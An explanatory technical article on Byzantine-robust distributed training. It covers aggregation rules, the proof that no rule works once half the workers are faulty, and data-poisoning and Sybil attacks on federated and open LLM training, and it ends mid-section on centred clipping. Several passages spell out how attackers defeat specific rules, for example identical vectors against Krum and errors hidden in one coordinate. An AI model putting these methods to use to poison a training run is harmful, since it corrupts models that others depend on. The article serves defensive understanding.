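# Why Byzantine-robust training fails when many workers are faulty, and the 50 percent barrier

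## Training a model with workers that may be faulty

Byzantine-robust training is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model across many computers when some of them may return wrong results. Each computer, or worker, processes a share of the data and reports to a central server, which combines the reports into one model. The robust methods change the combining step so that a few bad reports do little harm. Their guarantees weaken as the share of faulty workers grows. Many of the methods fail well before half the workers are faulty, and at one half no method of this kind can guarantee a good model. Much of the reason is that the server has so little information in a single round of training.

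### One round

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function measures how badly the model does on some data, and the gradient of the loss is the vector pointing in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Distributed gradient descent repeats that step with many workers supplying the gradients. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, set out the loop in a form that most of the literature shares:

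1. The server broadcasts the current model θ to all n workers.
2. Each honest worker computes a gradient at θ on its own data and sends it back.
3. Each faulty worker sends any vector at all.
4. The server applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns the n received vectors into a single vector g.
5. The server updates the model to θ − γg, where γ is the step size, and the next round begins.

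The faulty workers in step 3 are called Byzantine workers. Leslie Lamport and co-authors introduced the term in 1982 for parts of a computer system that may behave in any way, through malfunction or malice, and may coordinate with one another. In the model used in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the server treats a missing message as a vector of zeros, so a crashed worker is a mild case of a Byzantine one.

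If f of the n workers are Byzantine, the honest fraction is ρ = (n − f)/n. Robust training aims to minimize the honest loss, Q(θ), which is the average of the n − f honest workers' losses, because the other f losses may rest on false data. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm (f, ε)-resilient if it outputs a model whose honest loss is within ε of the minimum, whichever f workers are faulty and whatever they send. The breakdown point is the fraction of faulty workers at which no finite ε bounds the worst-case error.

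### What one worker can do to an average

Ordinary training aggregates gradients by taking their plain average, which has a breakdown point of zero because one faulty worker can move it to any value. Suppose ten workers are training a model with one parameter. Nine honest workers send gradients between 1.8 and 2.2 that add up to 18, so the honest average is 2. An attacker controls the tenth worker and wants the server to compute an average of −50. The ten gradients must then add up to −500, so the tenth worker sends −518. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves up by 5 when it should have moved down by 0.2. In a model with a billion parameters, the attacker does the same subtraction for each one.

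Weighting the workers unequally does not protect training from a faulty worker. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the server computes any fixed linear combination λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ of the vectors it receives, with nonzero weights, a single worker can make the result equal any vector U. That worker subtracts the others' weighted sum from U, divides by its own weight, and sends the resulting vector. The server could prevent this by giving the faulty worker zero weight, but it would have to know which worker is faulty. An attacker who cannot see the other workers' vectors cannot set the result exactly, but can still dominate it by sending a large enough vector.

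That proof covers the worst case, and attacks can do less damage in practice. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) studied federated learning, in which phones or institutions train a shared model without sharing their data. It argued that plain averaging holds up at the tiny shares of compromised devices that a large production system would plausibly face. With 0.01% of clients sending malicious updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on the image benchmark CIFAR10 and from 83.4% to 73.4% on the handwriting benchmark FEMNIST. The damage is probably limited in part because the server uses updates from only some of the clients in each round. If it drew 50 at random, only about one round in 200 would include a compromised client. The proof still applies to those rounds, and the ten-point drop on FEMNIST is large given that only one client in ten thousand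 was malicious.

The obvious fix is to replace the average with a rule less sensitive to extreme values, usually the median of each coordinate, the trimmed mean (which drops the extremes before averaging) or Krum (which picks the vector closest to its neighbours). All three need a majority of the workers to be honest. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *Byzantine Machine Learning* as n − 2f > 0, where f of the n workers are faulty.

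### Why honest workers disagree

Robust aggregation would be easy if every honest worker computed an exact gradient on the same data. The server would receive n − f identical vectors and, if these were the majority, could take the most common vector. In practice, honest workers send different vectors for two reasons.

The first is noise. At each step, a worker with a million examples usually computes its gradient on a small random batch of them. This stochastic gradient is right on average but off by a random amount each round. Its variance, σ², is the average squared size of that error. Larger batches reduce the variance. A batch of 100 examples has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single example but takes a hundred times as much computation.

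The other reason honest gradients differ is that workers may hold different data. An operator who owns the whole dataset can shuffle it before dividing it, so that all workers sample from the same distribution. Hospitals cannot do this with patient records. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, split real admissions unevenly among ten simulated hospitals, and in one split the death rate ranged from 0.11% at one hospital to 10.5% at another. Honest gradients from such workers point in different directions even when each is exact, so no batch size can remove the difference.

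Both kinds of disagreement make an attacker's vectors harder to detect. If a bad vector is no farther from the honest average than some honest vectors are, it is hard to reject without also rejecting honest ones.

### The shape of the loss

The damage a corrupted gradient does also depends on the loss function, and theorems in this field nearly always assume something about its shape. The mildest assumption is smoothness. A loss Q is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, ‖∇Q(θ′) − ∇Q(θ)‖ ≤ L‖θ′ − θ‖. Without some such limit, the server could not use the gradient at one point to predict the loss a short step away.

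A convex loss is bowl-shaped: it never dips below any of its tangents, so every low point is a global minimum. It is μ-strongly convex if it also curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least μ > 0:

Q(θ′) ≥ Q(θ) + ⟨∇Q(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ + (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

When μ is zero, the condition reduces to ordinary convexity, which allows the loss to be flat along the bottom. The loss ½(100a² + b²), with parameters a and b, is a steep-sided valley with L = 100 and μ = 1. The ratio L/μ, here 100, is called the condition number.

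The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is weaker than strong convexity and can hold even when the loss is not convex. It requires that ‖∇Q(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(Q(θ) − Q\*), where Q\* is the minimum, so the gradient cannot be small while the loss is far above its minimum. This is useful when faulty workers keep the server from reducing the gradient to zero. If training stalls at a gradient of length 0.1 and μ = 1, the loss is at most 0.005 above the minimum. If μ = 0.01, the loss could be as much as 0.5 above it.

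Neural networks have non-convex losses, which generally satisfy none of these conditions except, at best, smoothness. The usual goal is therefore a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This point may be a good minimum, a poor local minimum or a saddle point. Guarantees for non-convex training typically bound the average squared length of the gradient over the run, which does not establish how good the final model is.

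### What the server knows and what the attackers know

The usual threat model deliberately gives the attackers much more knowledge than the server. The server is honest and reliable, but it has no data of its own for testing updates; Ruan and colleagues call this the "blind" server. It also does not know which workers are faulty. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the attackers know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that the other workers propose, and collude. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) makes much the same assumptions. It also treats f as an upper limit on the number of faulty workers and analyses the worst case, in which exactly f workers misbehave.

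Few real attackers see every honest gradient. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), for example, assume in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that attackers observe only the shared model as it changes from round to round. Assuming that attackers can see them all is still useful, because a guarantee that holds under this assumption also covers weaker attackers and accidents, including accidents nobody thought to model. However, a method may do much better against ordinary faults than its worst-case bound suggests.

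### Where many faulty workers could come from

Hardware is the most familiar source of wrong results. Silent data corruption occurs when a chip computes a wrong value without raising an error, so the value enters gradients and updates as if it were valid. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect training at Gemini's scale every one to two weeks. Some come from temporary disturbances such as particle strikes, while *LLM-PRISM* (2026) concentrates on permanent defects, which can repeatedly perturb gradients without being detected. Crashes are far more frequent. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 405B on 16,384 processors. But a crash is visible, and the operator can restart the job. A silent fault in one chip makes one worker faulty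 among thousands, far fewer than half.

A software bug can affect many workers, because they usually run the same code. *TTrace* (2025) reports a tool that detected 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two widely used training libraries, along with three new ones that NVIDIA confirmed. Such a bug could make every worker wrong in the same way, so comparing the workers would not reveal it.

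Faulty workers can also form a majority by chance. When the server samples only a few workers per round, it may draw mostly faulty ones in some rounds, even if they are a minority overall (*Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, 2025).

The most direct way for an attacker to gain a majority, though, is to register many times. Douceur named this attack in *The Sybil Attack* and showed that, without a central authority to certify identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) note that an attacker can emulate many fake phones on a single machine, whereas taking over real devices means getting malware past each one's defences. They therefore distinguish research that assumes under 1% of real clients are compromised from research that assumes more than 10% of clients are fake. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue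 against assuming large attacks on well-guarded systems, since a quarter of the users of Google's Gboard keyboard would be 250 million phones. A faulty majority is hard to take seriously in such a system, but in one that anybody can join, its plausibility depends mostly on how much money or effort it takes to create an extra identity.

Open systems of that kind now train large language models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by unvetted participants. Avraham and colleagues describe an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained by 330 contributor machines. Neither project relies only on the aggregation rule for safety. Avraham and colleagues' system, Agora, checks the software package of each machine that joins. Covenant-72B has a validator that measures how much an update lowers the loss on small batches of data,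 and penalizes participants whose updates help more on random data than on the data assigned to them. This makes it harder to pass off one machine's work as contributions from several participants.

Fake workers can do harm even when they are far from a majority. Fung and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and added fake workers that held images of 1s labeled as 7s. With one fake worker, the model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and with two, 96.2%. Accuracy on the other digits hardly changed. The two fakes were only a sixth of all workers, but they outnumbered the one honest worker that held images of 1s.

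Tertulino and colleagues simulated ten hospitals training a model to predict deaths in hospital, with a group of fake participants joining from the tenth round. They measured AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without an attack, the plain average reached about 0.87. When five fakes all sent the same random vector, the average fell to 0.57, while the median stayed at 0.89. With ten fakes, half of all participants, the median fell to 0.50, and Krum and the trimmed mean fell below 0.5. Krum withstood ten fakes that each added different random noise, because their vectors were then far apart and none appeared central. An attacker who knows that the server uses Krum would leave the noise out. When ten fakes trained on real records with the labels reversed, all three rules ended below 0.2, meaning that their models mostly ranked patients who survived as more likely to die than those who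 died.

FoolsGold, a defence proposed by Fung and colleagues, gives little weight to workers whose updates closely resemble one another. It withstood fake workers that sent identical updates, even when they made up 60% of all workers. When noise was added to the fakes' updates, they became less similar to one another than the honest hospitals' updates were, and five fakes were enough to take over the model.

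Checking identities worked at every share of fake hospitals. When the server accepted updates only from hospitals with a credential from a trusted issuer, it excluded the fakes, and accuracy matched the runs without an attack. The check did not protect against real hospitals that cheated. When the two largest of the ten hospitals reversed their own labels, mean AUC fell to 0.41 with the identity check and a plain average. With the same check and a median, it stayed at 0.89, because the median can tolerate two faulty hospitals in ten.

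## Why no method can succeed once half the workers are faulty

The median failed in Tertulino and colleagues' simulation when half of the participants were fake. Another aggregation rule might have survived that particular attack, but no rule survives every attack once half the workers are faulty. The faulty workers can create a competing answer with exactly as much support as the honest one, so the server has no basis for choosing between them.

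### Two groups of five

Suppose ten workers are training a model with one parameter θ, and the server knows up to five of them may be faulty. Five workers, group A, report gradients of the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0. The other five, group B, report gradients of (θ − z)²/2, which is lowest at θ = z. Whenever the server broadcasts θ, it gets back five copies of θ and five copies of θ − z.

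Perhaps group A is honest and B has invented a false loss. Perhaps B is honest and A has done the inventing. The server receives the same numbers from the same workers either way, so a deterministic method must end with the same output, θ̂, either way. If A is honest, the honest loss at θ̂ is θ̂²/2 above its minimum. If B is honest, the excess is (θ̂ − z)²/2. No number is closer than z/2 to both 0 and z, so for at least one choice of honest group

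excess loss ≥ ½(z/2)² = z²/8.

The best compromise is the midpoint, z/2, which gives an excess of z²/8 whichever group is honest. That is 12.5 for z = 10 and 125,000 for z = 1,000. The attackers can make z as large as they like, so no algorithm is (f, ε)-resilient for any finite ε.

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, proved the limit with just two workers, one of them faulty. The faulty worker copies the honest worker's loss function and shifts it by slightly more than 2ε, so any output within ε of one minimum is more than ε from the other. They measure error by distance from the minimum because excess loss depends on the scale of the loss function. For example, multiplying every loss by 100 multiplies the excess loss by 100 without changing which model is best. The limit is one half under both measures.

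The losses in the ten-worker example are about as easy to optimize as losses get. Both are smooth and strongly convex, with L = μ = 1, so the condition number L/μ is 1. A guarantee for any broader class of losses, including non-convex ones, would have to cover this case too. Aiming only for a stationary point doesn't help, because the honest gradient at θ̂ is θ̂ or θ̂ − z, depending on which group is honest, and at least one of these has squared length z²/4 or more.

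### What does not help

Even perfect agreement among the honest workers is not enough once half the workers are faulty. In the example, the five honest workers have the same loss and noiseless gradients, so they all send the same vector. But the five faulty workers all send a different one, so the server can't identify the honest vector by choosing the most common.

Bareilles and colleagues showed that the best possible guarantee on a server's error weakens as the share of faulty workers approaches one half. They measure an aggregation rule by its robustness coefficient κ, which is the worst-case squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest vectors. They proved that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every robust rule. With ten workers, this floor is 0.125 for one faulty worker, 0.75 for three and 2 for four. In these cases, a server with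 a good rule can shrink its error by getting the honest workers to agree more closely, since the error is at most κ times their variance. With five faulty workers, the denominator is zero, so there is no finite κ and no such bound. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, likewise showed that the error can be infinite when more than half the vectors are faulty.

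More rounds of training do not help identify the faulty group. Group B answers every broadcast just as honest workers with a minimum at z would, so both groups' records are still consistent after ten thousand rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues found that tracking workers over time helps against a faulty minority that hides small errors in the noise, but here neither record contains anything that reveals which group is faulty. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) gives a lower bound for faulty minorities when the honest workers hold different data, and that bound is also independent of how many gradients the workers compute and how long the run lasts.

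A cleverer rule also fails, because the proof assumes only that the rule's output depends on the messages. The server could cluster the vectors, score workers by reputation or run a neural network trained to detect attacks. If it asked each worker for its entire loss function instead of one gradient at a time, it would receive five copies of θ²/2 and five of (θ − z)²/2, and the proof would still apply.

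With one more honest worker, a simple but inefficient method works. Suppose four of the ten workers are faulty and all ten send in their loss functions. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya's method finds the minimum for every group of six workers, compares it with the minimum for every pair inside that group, and picks the group whose pairs deviate least from it. This takes 210 groups with 15 pairs each. Any group of six contains at least two honest workers, so if false losses move the group's minimum far from the right answer, it will also be far from the minimum for some honest pair. If the minimum for any two or more honest workers is within ε of the minimum for all six, the output is within 2ε of the right answer, and if the honest losses are identical, the output is exactly right. With five faulty workers, the server would have to consider groups of five, and such a group may contain no honest workers.

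Giving each worker more data makes honest gradients more precise but doesn't remove the barrier, because faulty workers can claim to have just as much. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves this with a case in which half the workers have data pointing to −1 and half to +1, with one left at 0 if the total is odd. The proof assumes an algorithm that, given as much data per worker as it needs, outputs a value within 1/2 of the honest answer with probability at least 2/3. Either half could be the honest one, so the guarantee must hold for both −1 and +1. Two events that each have a probability of at least 2/3 must happen together at least a third of the time, so the output would sometimes be within 1/2 of both −1 and +1, which is impossible.

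Because this argument is about probabilities, it also covers servers that make random choices, which Liu, Gupta and Vaidya's proof does not. A server that flips a coin between 0 and z is exactly right half the time, whichever group is honest, while the midpoint is never exactly right. But when the coin picks the wrong value, the excess is z²/2, so the expected excess is z²/4, twice that of the midpoint.

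No randomized method has a lower worst-case expected loss than the midpoint. For every θ, the two possible excesses, θ²/2 and (θ − z)²/2, add up to at least z²/4. Their expected values do too, so at least one of them is z²/8 or more, and the midpoint's excess is exactly z²/8 in both cases. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) contains a similar two-case bound on expected loss when a minority of workers is faulty. No randomized method has better worst-case odds of success than the coin, either. If the acceptable ranges around 0 and z do not overlap, the chances of landing in them add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most 1/2. Flipping the coin repeatedly would eventually produce both answers, but the server still could not tell which to keep.

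### When the honest workers are a minority

When attackers control more than half the workers, they can present several false answers at once. Suppose only three of ten workers are honest. The seven faulty workers can form two groups of three, with one left over, so the server receives reports from three groups with minima at, for example, 0, z and 2z. The only guarantee is that at least three workers are honest, so any of the three groups could be the honest one.

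If f of n workers are faulty, the workers can form at most ⌊n/(n − f)⌋ = ⌊1/ρ⌋ separate groups as large as the honest one, where ρ is the honest fraction and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is the number of equally plausible answers. It is 1 while honest workers are a majority and rises to 2 when ρ falls to one half, which is the 50 percent barrier. It is 3 when ρ is one third and 10 when ρ is one tenth. A server that guesses among the groups can guarantee a success rate of at most 1/⌊1/ρ⌋.

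All seven faulty workers could report the same false answer instead of splitting up evenly. A server that accepted the largest group's answer would then be wrong every time.

The same count appears in statistics, for datasets that contain mostly bad points. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, start from the symmetric case in which half the data is real and the other half has the same distribution shifted by a large amount. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), if a smaller share α of the data is real, an adversary can create a number of clusters proportional to 1/α, each of which looks like real data with a different mean. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) treats estimating a single mean as ill-posed, because each cluster's mean is an equally valid solution.

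Noise spreads out the vectors in each group, but it does not greatly increase the number of widely separated answers. In any group of n − f vectors with variance s², at least half must lie within √2·s of the group's mean, or the variance would be larger than s². If two such groups have means more than 2√2·s apart, these inner halves cannot overlap. Each half contains at least (n − f)/2 workers, so at most 2/ρ groups can have means this far from one another. An attacker can make many more answers plausible, but they must cluster around a few points.

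### From robust statistics to distributed training

*Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the breakdown point to Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis and a 1971 paper. In 1983, Donoho and Huber popularised a simpler version for finite samples, defined as the smallest fraction of the data points that an adversary must replace to push an estimate arbitrarily far away. For a sample of n points, this is 1/n for the mean and about one half for the median.

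By that definition, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero has a perfect breakdown point of 1. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) mentions the training equivalent, a server that outputs zero whatever the workers send, which is immune to faults but useless. Statisticians exclude such estimators by requiring translation equivariance: if every data point moves by c, the estimate must also move by c. Donoho showed in 1982 that the breakdown point of a translation-equivariant location estimator is at most ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for n data points, and that some estimators reach this bound (Rousseeuw, 2005, *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*). For ten points, the bound is one half. Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw (1991), among others, worked on the theory in several dimensions.

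Oja (2005), in a discussion with the same title, gives a one-line proof for a sample of even size. Given 2k data points, an adversary can either move the first k up by c or move the last k down by c. The two corrupted datasets are identical except that every point in one is c higher, so an equivariant estimator's outputs on them differ by exactly c. As c grows, at least one output must move far from the original estimate, even though the adversary has moved only half the points. This is an older form of the argument about groups A and B.

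The definition of (f, ε)-resilience needs no equivariance condition, because it compares the output with the honest minimum rather than with what the same method would produce on clean data. A server that always outputs zero fails this test whenever the honest minimum is far from zero, even if every worker is honest.

Davies and Gather also show that the statistical limit depends heavily on its assumptions. If the answer is known to lie within a certain range, an estimator can use that range to reach a breakdown point of 1. A server can do something similar by keeping the model inside a fixed region. If the honest minimum in the ten-worker example must lie between 0 and 10, the midpoint's excess loss cannot exceed 12.5. The method has technically not broken down because this loss is finite, but it may still be far too large for the model to be useful.

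Another example combines the sample 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 with the same three numbers shifted by λ. As λ grows, this combined sample breaks every translation-equivariant estimator. If one of the shifted numbers is off by just 0.01, the median still breaks, but some specially designed equivariant estimators do not. The proof needs the two halves to match exactly, apart from the shift. Attackers who see the honest vectors can arrange that, but a batch of broken chips probably would not, so the limit applies to deliberate attacks or very unlucky accidents.

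Su and Vaidya introduced the problem of distributed optimization with Byzantine workers in 2016. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya used a two-worker proof to show that the one-half limit also applies to this problem. Allouah and colleagues later used a more elaborate pair of cases to show that the limit falls to 1/(2 + B²) when the differences between honest workers' gradients grow with the honest gradient at a rate B.

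The old theorem implies only that methods for a faulty majority must give up one of the theorem's assumptions. Using a small clean dataset is one way to do that, but there are others. Liu, Huang and colleagues therefore draw too strong a conclusion in their recent paper, *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, when they cite Hampel's 1971 paper as the reason such methods need clean data.

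### Why the limit is not one third

The one-half limit for training differs from the one-third limit in the Byzantine generals problem, which gave Byzantine workers their name. In that problem, several generals must agree on a plan by sending messages to one another, and some of them are traitors. With ordinary messages, the loyal generals can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of all the generals are traitors.

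A single traitor among three generals is enough to make agreement impossible. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare notes. The first lieutenant was ordered to attack, but the second reports being told to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander gave two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying.

A trusted server removes this difficulty. Each worker sends its gradient only to the server, so it cannot send different values to different recipients, and all workers receive the same model in return. The only remaining problem is choosing which gradients to use, and an honest majority can be enough for that. Without a server, according to Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, workers that are all connected to one another can simulate a server-based algorithm through a broadcast protocol, provided that f < n/3. With ten workers, this approach could tolerate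 three faulty ones, while a server could tolerate four.

Lamport and co-authors showed that loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors if their messages carry digital signatures that nobody can forge. Signatures don't change the one-half limit in training, because they prove which worker sent a gradient but not that the worker computed it honestly.

### The premises of the proof

The proof relies on four assumptions, and a method that gives up any one of them may be able to get past one half:

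- The server has no information apart from the workers' messages. Anything else that favours 0 over z, such as a small set of trusted data on which to compare the two models, would break the tie.
- The server must output a single model. If it could return both 0 and z, its list would contain the right answer whichever group was honest. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024) take this route in *LiD-FL*, with a list of at least ⌊1/ρ⌋ models.
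- Faulty workers can send any messages they like, and so can pass for honest workers with different data. Many real faults are less capable. If eight of ten workers sent unrelated random vectors and the two honest ones sent identical gradients, the server could pick out the matching pair.
- The server cannot check a worker's computation. Karimireddy and colleagues note that an operator with full control of the workers, as in a datacenter, can use error-correcting codes to repair wrong results, but that this is not possible when the data stays with untrusted workers. Checking the arithmetic alone would also not be enough. In the ten-worker example, the faulty group sends perfectly correct gradients of a false loss, so the server would need to know which data each worker was supposed to use.

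## How the standard aggregation rules work and where each one fails

A server can still train a model when most workers are honest, but how well depends on the aggregation rule. Some rules need far more than a bare majority of honest workers, and the rules fail in different ways when too many workers are faulty.

An example with ten workers shows most of the differences between the rules. Suppose the model has one parameter and every faulty worker sends a gradient of −100. With four faulty workers, the six honest ones send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The fifth and sixth workers to become faulty are the two that sent 1.0, so the honest average stays at 1. The plain average of all ten gradients is −39.4 with four faulty workers, −49.5 with five and −59.6 with six.

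### Medians and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median handles each of the model's parameters separately. For each one, the server sorts the n values it received and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two if n is even. With ten workers, those two are the fifth and sixth smallest:

- With four faulty workers, they are 0.8 and 0.9, so the median is 0.85.
- With five, they are −100 and 0.8, so the median is −49.6.
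- With six, both are −100, and so is the median.

The median always falls between the smallest and largest honest values, however extreme the faulty ones are, as long as n > 2f. Attackers can still pull it towards either end of that range. In the example, four low values shift it from 1 to 0.85. With six faulty workers, the median is further from the truth than the plain average, because the honest values no longer affect it.

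The trimmed mean discards the b largest and b smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2b, where b must be at least f and less than n/2. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) argues that any faulty value that survives trimming lies within the range of the honest values. A faulty value larger than every honest value must be among the f largest, so trimming removes it, and a faulty value smaller than every honest value is removed in the same way.

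If the server trims four of the ten values from each end, only the middle two remain, so the result equals the median (0.85, −49.6 and −100). Trimming five from each end would leave nothing to average, so the server cannot tolerate faults in half or more of the workers by trimming more.

Trimming too little is a more ordinary mistake. If the server trims two values from each end when four workers are faulty, two of the −100s remain and the result is −32.7. The attackers could make it as low as they liked by sending more negative numbers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) uses the trimmed mean to show that a guarantee against a given number of faulty workers may give no protection against even one more.

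Trimming less lets the server average more honest gradients. Trimming one value from each end keeps eight of the ten, whereas the median uses only two. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* shows that this can affect accuracy. For strongly convex losses, the trimmed mean achieves the best possible error rate, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's guarantee for the median matches that rate only if each worker has at least roughly as many data points as there are workers.

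Both rules can output a combination of numbers that no single worker sent. The geometric median instead treats each gradient as one point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all n points. When there is only one parameter, this is the ordinary median.

In higher dimensions, we can picture each vector pulling the estimate toward itself. With the plain average, the pull grows with distance, so one extreme vector can drag the estimate anywhere. With the geometric median, every vector pulls with the same strength regardless of distance, so the honest vectors can outpull the faulty ones as long as n > 2f.

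*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with f faulty workers out of n, the geometric median's distance from the honest average is at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the average distance of the honest vectors from it. With four faulty workers out of ten, that factor is six. With five, the denominator is zero, so the formula gives no limit. If all five send the same vector, their combined pull is enough to hold the estimate at that vector against the five honest workers.

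The geometric median has no simple formula. According to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), servers in practice approximate it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly computes a weighted average that gives distant vectors less weight.

### Krum

Krum selects one of the vectors that the workers sent. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two faulty workers can defeat the simplest rule for doing this, which is to choose the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. For example, if eight honest gradients add up to 8 and the two faulty workers send −908 and −100, the average of all ten is −100. The average of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server would choose −100.

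A safer method examines every group of n − f vectors and averages the most tightly clustered one. But with 57 workers, 27 of them faulty, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups to examine. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, calculated that a server checking a billion groups a second would need more than five months for a single round.

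Krum avoids this search by ignoring the vectors farthest from each candidate. It scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 closest neighbours and outputs the vector with the lowest score. Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee for n ≥ 2f + 3, so with ten workers it covers up to three faulty ones.

In the example, Krum also tolerates four faulty workers. Each vector's score then uses its four nearest neighbours. A gradient of 1.0 has a score of 0.06. A faulty vector has three identical copies at distance zero, but its fourth neighbour is the honest value 0.8, so its score is 100.8², or about 10,161. Krum outputs 1.0, which is the average of the honest gradients.

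With five faulty workers, the score uses only three neighbours. Every faulty vector has four identical copies, so its score is zero. The honest gradients all differ slightly, so their scores are above zero, and Krum outputs −100. The same happens with six faulty workers. Krum selects a vector from the tightest cluster, and identical vectors form the tightest cluster possible. If the honest vectors were also identical, all the scores would be zero, and Blanchard and colleagues' tie-break would select the lowest-numbered worker.

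Identical vectors can defeat the original version of Krum even when the faulty workers are a minority. With four faulty workers out of nine, the score uses three neighbours, and each faulty vector matches the other three, so its score is again zero. This attack works whenever n ≤ 2f + 1.

Allouah and colleagues removed this weakness by having Krum ignore the f farthest vectors instead of the f + 1 farthest. With nine workers, four of them faulty, each faulty vector's score then includes its distance to at least one honest vector, so the score is high if the faulty vector is far from the honest ones. This version has a guarantee whenever a majority of workers are honest.

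### Multi-Krum

Krum uses only one vector and discards the rest, even if nearly all of them are honest. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Multi-Krum, which runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen vector each time, until the server has m vectors to average. Their guarantee for Multi-Krum requires 2f + 2 < n − m, so with ten workers and one faulty, m can be at most 5.

In the simpler version now in use, the server computes the scores once and averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* sets m = n − f, while *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) uses m = n − f − 2. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this version had a guarantee.

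With four faulty workers in the example and m = 6, Multi-Krum averages the six honest gradients and gets exactly 1. With five faulty workers and m = 5, it averages the five faulty vectors and gets −100. If m is larger than n − f, the average must include at least one faulty vector, however high its score. For example, four faulty workers and m = 7 give −13.4.

### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan because rules that compare whole vectors by distance can miss a large error in a single coordinate. Suppose a model has a million parameters and each honest gradient differs from the average by about 0.01 in every coordinate. Each honest gradient is then about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 away from the average. An attacker can send a vector that matches the honest average except in one coordinate, where it is off by 10. This vector is as close to the average as an honest one, although its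 error in that coordinate is a thousand times the normal amount.

Their attack adds the largest error the aggregation rule will accept to a single coordinate, and has every faulty worker send the same vector. Against Krum, the identical copies also lower one another's scores. Training may still converge, as the rule's theorem guarantees, but to a useless model. They reported that one faulty worker could do this to any of the robust rules known at the time.

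Bulyan combines Krum, or another robust rule, with a median-like step for each coordinate:

1. The server runs Krum, moves the chosen vector to a separate list and repeats with the remaining vectors until the list contains n − 2f.
2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the listed values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

At most f of the listed vectors are faulty. When n ≥ 4f + 3, the list has at least 2f + 3 entries, so most are honest. The median of each coordinate therefore lies within the range of the honest values, which prevents an attacker from making one coordinate wildly wrong. According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, the error an attacker can hide in a coordinate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters, whereas under the older rules it grows at least in proportion to √d.

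However, Bulyan needs more than three quarters of the workers to be honest. It can handle at most 1 faulty worker out of 10, 4 out of 20, or 24 out of 100. With 5 faulty workers out of 20, the second step would average 20 − 4 × 5 = 0 values, so the server could not compute an output.

### Centred clipping

Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, limits how far each worker can move the result. The server starts with a guess y, such as the previous round's result. It measures the difference between each worker's vector and y, shortens any difference longer than a threshold τ to length τ, and moves y by the average of these shortened differences:

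y ← y + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − y) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − y‖).

It can repeat this step several times. Each faulty worker moves the estimate by at most τ/n per step, no matter what it sends.

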